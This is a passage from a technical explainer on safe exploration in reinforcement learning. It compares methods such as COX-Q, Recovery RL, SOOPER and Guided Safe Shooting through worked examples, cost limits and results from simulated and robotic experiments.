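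Q_r^upper(s, a) − λ̄ Q_c^lower(s, a), with λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Q_c^lower)).

The upper estimate adds a margin for the critics' disagreement to the predicted reward, and the lower estimate subtracts one from the predicted tail cost. Unfamiliar actions therefore look better than they would under the average estimates, whereas most safe methods use pessimistic estimates in training. If the predicted cost is below the limit, its weight λ̄ shrinks and exploration favours reward.

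Optimism can correct an overestimated cost while incurring little cost, but when the low estimate is wrong, the agent incurs the true cost. According to the paper, ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at deployment.

### How COX-Q limits exploration

COX-Q, Li and colleagues' method using truncated quantile critics, adds cost limits to this kind of exploration. It chooses the direction of the shift, then its length, and adjusts the maximum length according to recent costs.

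Let g_r and g_c be the directions in which predicted reward and predicted cost rise fastest. While the predicted cost is within the limit d, the agent explores along g_r alone (the paper's pseudocode also subtracts λg_c here). When the predicted cost exceeds d, COX-Q starts from g_r − λg_c. This direction can still raise the cost if the reward gradient is much larger than the cost gradient, so COX-Q removes the part that would raise cost or lower reward.

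Suppose a car can change its throttle and steer towards or away from a parked truck, and its policy varies both equally. Each unit of throttle raises the predicted reward by 4 and the predicted cost by 1. Each unit of steering towards the truck raises the predicted cost by 1. At λ = 1, the combined direction is 3 units more throttle and 1 unit of steering away, which would raise the predicted cost by 2. COX-Q changes this to 2 units more throttle and 2 units of steering away, so the predicted cost stays the same while the predicted reward still rises.

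For the length, let r be the remaining allowance, d minus the critics' average cost estimate, and let s be the rise in that estimate per unit of step. With η as the maximum step, the permitted step is

- η if s < 0;
- min(η, r/s) if s > 0 and r ≥ 0;
- 0 if s > 0 and r < 0, or if s = 0.

Suppose the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 9.4, and each unit of step adds 0.3 to the cost. The agent may then take a step of at most (10 − 9.4) / 0.3 = 2, even if η is 6. At a predicted cost of 7, it could take the full step of 6. At 10.5, it would not explore in that direction.

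This calculation considers one action at a time. The cost critic predicts costs as if the agent followed the learned policy afterwards, but the agent will explore again at the next step, and many small deviations that each look acceptable can together exceed the cost limit. Adjusting η from measured costs helps. The maximum step is meant to shrink when recent costs average more than d and to grow back when they average less. The formula as printed would do the opposite, so anyone implementing it should check the sign. In growing-batch learning, η should change only between rounds if the batch is to measure a single policy.

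Li and colleagues tested COX-Q with ten random seeds on robots with a speed limit. Its training cost stayed near or below the limit in the middle and late phases, while each comparison method that used replayed data had a higher training cost on at least one task. Using COX-Q's critics without optimistic exploration gave a lower training cost, though.

In navigation tasks, the exploration rule made little difference. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and COX-Q performed much like versions with ORAC's exploration or none. All of them exceeded the cost limit early on, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that biased cost estimates hold back performance more than exploration does when costs are sparse. If the critic predicts a cost of 2 when the true cost is 12, the step rule cannot keep the agent within the limit.

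### Training and test accidents in simulated driving

Li and colleagues also trained cars in SMARTS, a traffic simulator, for 512,000 steps and then ran 2,000 test episodes per scenario. Each cell in the table gives the number of unsafe events in training (collisions and driving off the road), followed by the number of collisions in the tests.

| Method | Intersection | T-junction | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
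| On-policy with PID control | 4,969 / 183 | 5,513 / 195 | 3,697 / 331 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,755 / 33 | 1,965 / 55 | 1,570 / 194 |
| CAL | 739 / 23 | 1,675 / 36 | 1,544 / 186 |
| TQC-ORAC | 3,589 / 18 | 3,837 / 28 | 3,215 / 97 |
| COX-Q | 1,123 / 12 | 1,794 / 21 | 1,665 / 99 |

TQC-ORAC combines ORAC's exploration with COX-Q's critics. At the intersection, it had fewer test collisions than CAL but almost five times as many unsafe events in training, so anyone who saw only the test results would have preferred it to CAL. COX-Q had the fewest test collisions there, but 384 more unsafe events in training than CAL. It had 11 fewer collisions than CAL per 2,000 test episodes, so if every unsafe event counts as one collision, it would need about 70,000 episodes after training to offset the extra unsafe events. Those extra events hardly matter in a simulator, but CAL might be the better choice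 on a real road.

Collision counts also leave out timeouts. In the overtaking scenario, TQC-ORAC and COX-Q had almost the same number of collisions, but TQC-ORAC ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 tests and COX-Q in none.

The trial used one random seed, so the gap between 12 and 18 test collisions could easily be due to chance. The training counts leave out the first 5,120 steps. The cost limit was only 0.01, so costs stayed above it throughout training, and Li and colleagues turned off the adjustment based on recent costs because it would have shrunk exploration to nothing. The trial therefore didn't test whether COX-Q can keep costs below a limit.

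They also found that the rule for ending episodes affected what the cars could learn. If an episode continued after an accident, a car that had left the road might sit there until time ran out. The replay buffer then filled with useless transitions, which severely hindered learning.

### Blocking risky actions

COX-Q shifts actions in a safer direction but never rejects one. A safety critic can be used to reject actions, because it estimates the chance that an action will lead to a failure. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train such a critic to overestimate the danger. They apply conservative Q-learning to risk, raising the prediction for the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones, so actions with little support in the data get higher risk estimates.

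The agent may carry out an action only if its predicted risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and a recent failure rate of 0.06, the threshold is 0.0004. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none is below the threshold.

With 100 equally dangerous actions and random errors like those in the five-action example, the lowest estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low, compared with 1.16 for five actions. The deliberate overestimate has to be larger than this error.

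In five simulated domains, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent learning purely online cannot avoid failures entirely, because it has to fail a few times to learn what counts as a failure.

### Replacing them with a recovery policy

Blocking can only choose among actions the policy proposes, so if a policy never brakes, drawing 100 actions from it will not produce braking. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a second policy, called the recovery policy, which is trained to minimise predicted risk. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward, and the recovery policy acts in its place when the safety critic rates its proposed action as too risky.

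The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, which people can produce under supervision, for example by steering a robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where a robot had to pull out a block without toppling others, 1,000 transitions of this data were enough for good performance. Skipping this stage did much more harm than freezing the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. This result is encouraging for growing-batch learning, where both would stay fixed during each round.

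Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times in an obstacle-avoidance task on a surgical robot, with three runs per method. The ratio excludes violations in the initial data. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy could not escape it. A person taking over at that point might have done better.

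### Handing over before the budget runs out

Recovery RL compares each action's risk with a fixed threshold, regardless of how much cost the episode has already accumulated. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keeps a running total. It needs a prior policy that already meets the limit, perhaps trained offline or in a simulator. The exploring policy may take action a at step t only if

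cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d.

The agent may take an exploratory action if the discounted cost so far plus γᵗQ is within the limit, where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that one action and following the prior policy from then on. Otherwise the prior policy acts. Suppose the limit is 20, the discounted cost so far is 9 and γᵗ is 0.8. If Q is 12, the sum is 18.6 and the agent may explore. If Q is 14.5, the sum is 20.6 and the prior policy acts. The agent can therefore visit states the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy can still finish the episode within the limit on expected cost.

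To make Q pessimistic, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the next state and adds their disagreement, multiplied by a constant, to the cost of each step. It then trains the exploring policy on episodes simulated with these networks. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still collect. The exploring policy thus learns to avoid a handover only when it can do better itself. A bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree encourages it to collect informative data. The method does not require a Lagrange multiplier for any of these steps.

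The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within d throughout training, although the cost of an individual episode can exceed d. The average loss of reward compared with the best safe policy also shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate.

The proof has several assumptions, and some are easier to check than others:

- The prior policy must be safe. An operator can measure its cost from its usual starting states, but the assumption also bounds its cost in every other state, including those that only the exploring policy reaches.
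- The true dynamics must always lie within the model's stated uncertainty. Held-out data can test this where data exist, but exploration goes where they are scarce.
- The dynamics, reward and cost must change smoothly, at rates with known bounds. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of an obstacle breaks this condition.
- Random disturbances must be independent and normally distributed. Recorded prediction errors give some evidence, though delays in motors or sensors can make successive errors depend on each other.

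The proof also requires a very large penalty on disagreement. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the multiplier is about 3,000. A disagreement of 0.001 would add 3 to the cost of each step, and the prior policy would almost always be in control.

SOOPER was the only one of four methods to meet the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks where the environment behaved differently from the one used to train the prior policy. Its reward matched or exceeded that of any other method that met the limit. It also met the limit in a task with camera images, and when its prior policy came from 2 million offline transitions.

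In the hardware test, a fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a prior policy trained in a simulator, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is some of the best evidence for safe learning on a physical machine, although a single run could have exceeded the limit without pushing the average over it.

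### How interventions change the recorded data

When a safety layer overrides an action, different parts of the learner need different records of that step, so Recovery RL keeps two datasets. The safety critic and the recovery policy train on the action the robot carried out, as a cost critic should. The task policy trains on the action it proposed, paired with the outcome of the recovery action.

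Pairing the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one is correct for the task policy. The override is now part of that policy's environment, and the policy needs to learn that proposing an unsafe action makes no progress on the task. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on the executed actions instead, the robot rarely completed its task.

Relabelled transitions stay accurate only while the safety layer behaves the same way. If the recovery policy or the risk threshold changes after round 3, the task data from rounds 1 to 3 describe overrides that may no longer happen. A growing-batch learner can store both the proposed and the executed action, and drop the relabelled transitions that the current safety layer would have handled differently. The task policy also can't be expected to be safe if the safety layer is removed at deployment, because it has learned that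 proposing unsafe actions is harmless.

Blocking also distorts off-policy evaluation unless the system records each action's probability after blocking. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates with probability 0.4, but the safety critic blocks every acceleration, so the agent always brakes. If the system records the policy's original probability of 0.6, a candidate policy that always brakes gets a weight of 1.67 per step instead of 1. After ten such steps, the episode has a weight of about 165 instead of 1.

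Interventions also affect how useful a batch is for the next update. If a fallback policy acts in 90% of steps, most of the new data describe the fallback rather than the candidate. The share of overridden steps is easy to log. A high share with costs far below the limit suggests that the safety layer is blocking harmless actions.

### Several policies in one long round

A policy that stays fixed for a long round can repeat the same behaviour for most of it. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, instead deploy ten policies per round. They train all ten in a learned model of the environment and reward them for producing different trajectories. The reward depends on the distance between the two most similar trajectories, since an average over all pairs could be high even if nine policies were nearly identical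 and only the tenth differed.

To keep the policies near the data, Najib and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the recorded actions and penalise only actions whose likelihood falls below a chosen threshold. The policies can differ within the region above that threshold, which widens automatically as varied data arrive and the fitted distribution spreads out. Engineers who know the safe ranges for sensor readings and how actions affect those readings can instead build the bounds into the policy.

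In a simulated industrial control task with built-in bounds, the operating cost (negative reward) fell from 216.5 in the initial data to 182.7 after four rounds with the diversity reward and to 188.9 without it. The difference of 6.2 is only slightly larger than the standard error of the result without the diversity reward, 4.8. With the likelihood penalty, the gap after three rounds was even smaller (194.0 against 196.8). The diversity reward did make results more consistent between runs.

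These figures measure only the policy that Najib and colleagues train without the diversity reward and use for evaluation. The other nine policies also collect data, so the gap between training and test cost appears here too. If the main policy cost 12 and the nine exploratory ones cost 21 each, the round would average 20.1 and exceed a cost limit of 20. An operator would have to test the whole mixture before the round starts.

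### Planning each action with a learned model

Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Safe Shooting*, keep the model fixed during each round and plan every action with it. Guided Safe Shooting (GuSS) starts with one episode of random actions, which has no protection, and retrains its model on all the data after each episode. In its simplest version, it works as follows at every step:

1. Generate 100 random sequences of 10 actions.
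2. Simulate each sequence in the model and add up its reward and cost.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest cost, and choose the one with the highest reward among them.
4. Carry out its first action, then plan again from the new state.

Two other versions replace the random sequences with small neural networks and use an evolutionary search called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found for each kind of behaviour. The tests used a pendulum that had to swing up without crossing a forbidden range of angles, and a double pendulum (Acrobot) whose reward increased with the height of its tip, but which had to stay below a certain height. The table gives the percentage of time spent in unsafe states, where "early" means the first 15% of training.

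| Method | Pendulum, all | Pendulum, early | Acrobot, all | Acrobot, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuSS, random sequences | 0.35 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.85 |
| GuSS, MAP-Elites | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 2.45 |
| GuSS, MAP-Elites with trade-offs | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.42 | 3.75 |
| Random sequences, cost ignored | 1.49 | 1.36 | 24.8 | 10.85 |
| CPO | 1.73 | 1.59 | 5.43 | 4.35 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.05 | 2.15 | 3.70 | 4.02 |

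CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which learn no model, also needed at least ten times as many steps. On Acrobot, a method that takes ten times as many steps, with three times the share of them unsafe, spends about thirty times as long in unsafe states. The advantage was smallest early in training on Acrobot, when the model had been trained on little data. The uncertainty is also large, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 1.05 percentage points around the 1.10% for random sequences.

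GuSS minimizes predicted cost at each step instead of applying a limit d, so it can miss reward that was available within a cost budget. It needs a known cost function and cannot account for dangers more than ten steps ahead. It also relies on a single model with no margin for error, and Paolo and colleagues suggest using models that estimate their own uncertainty.
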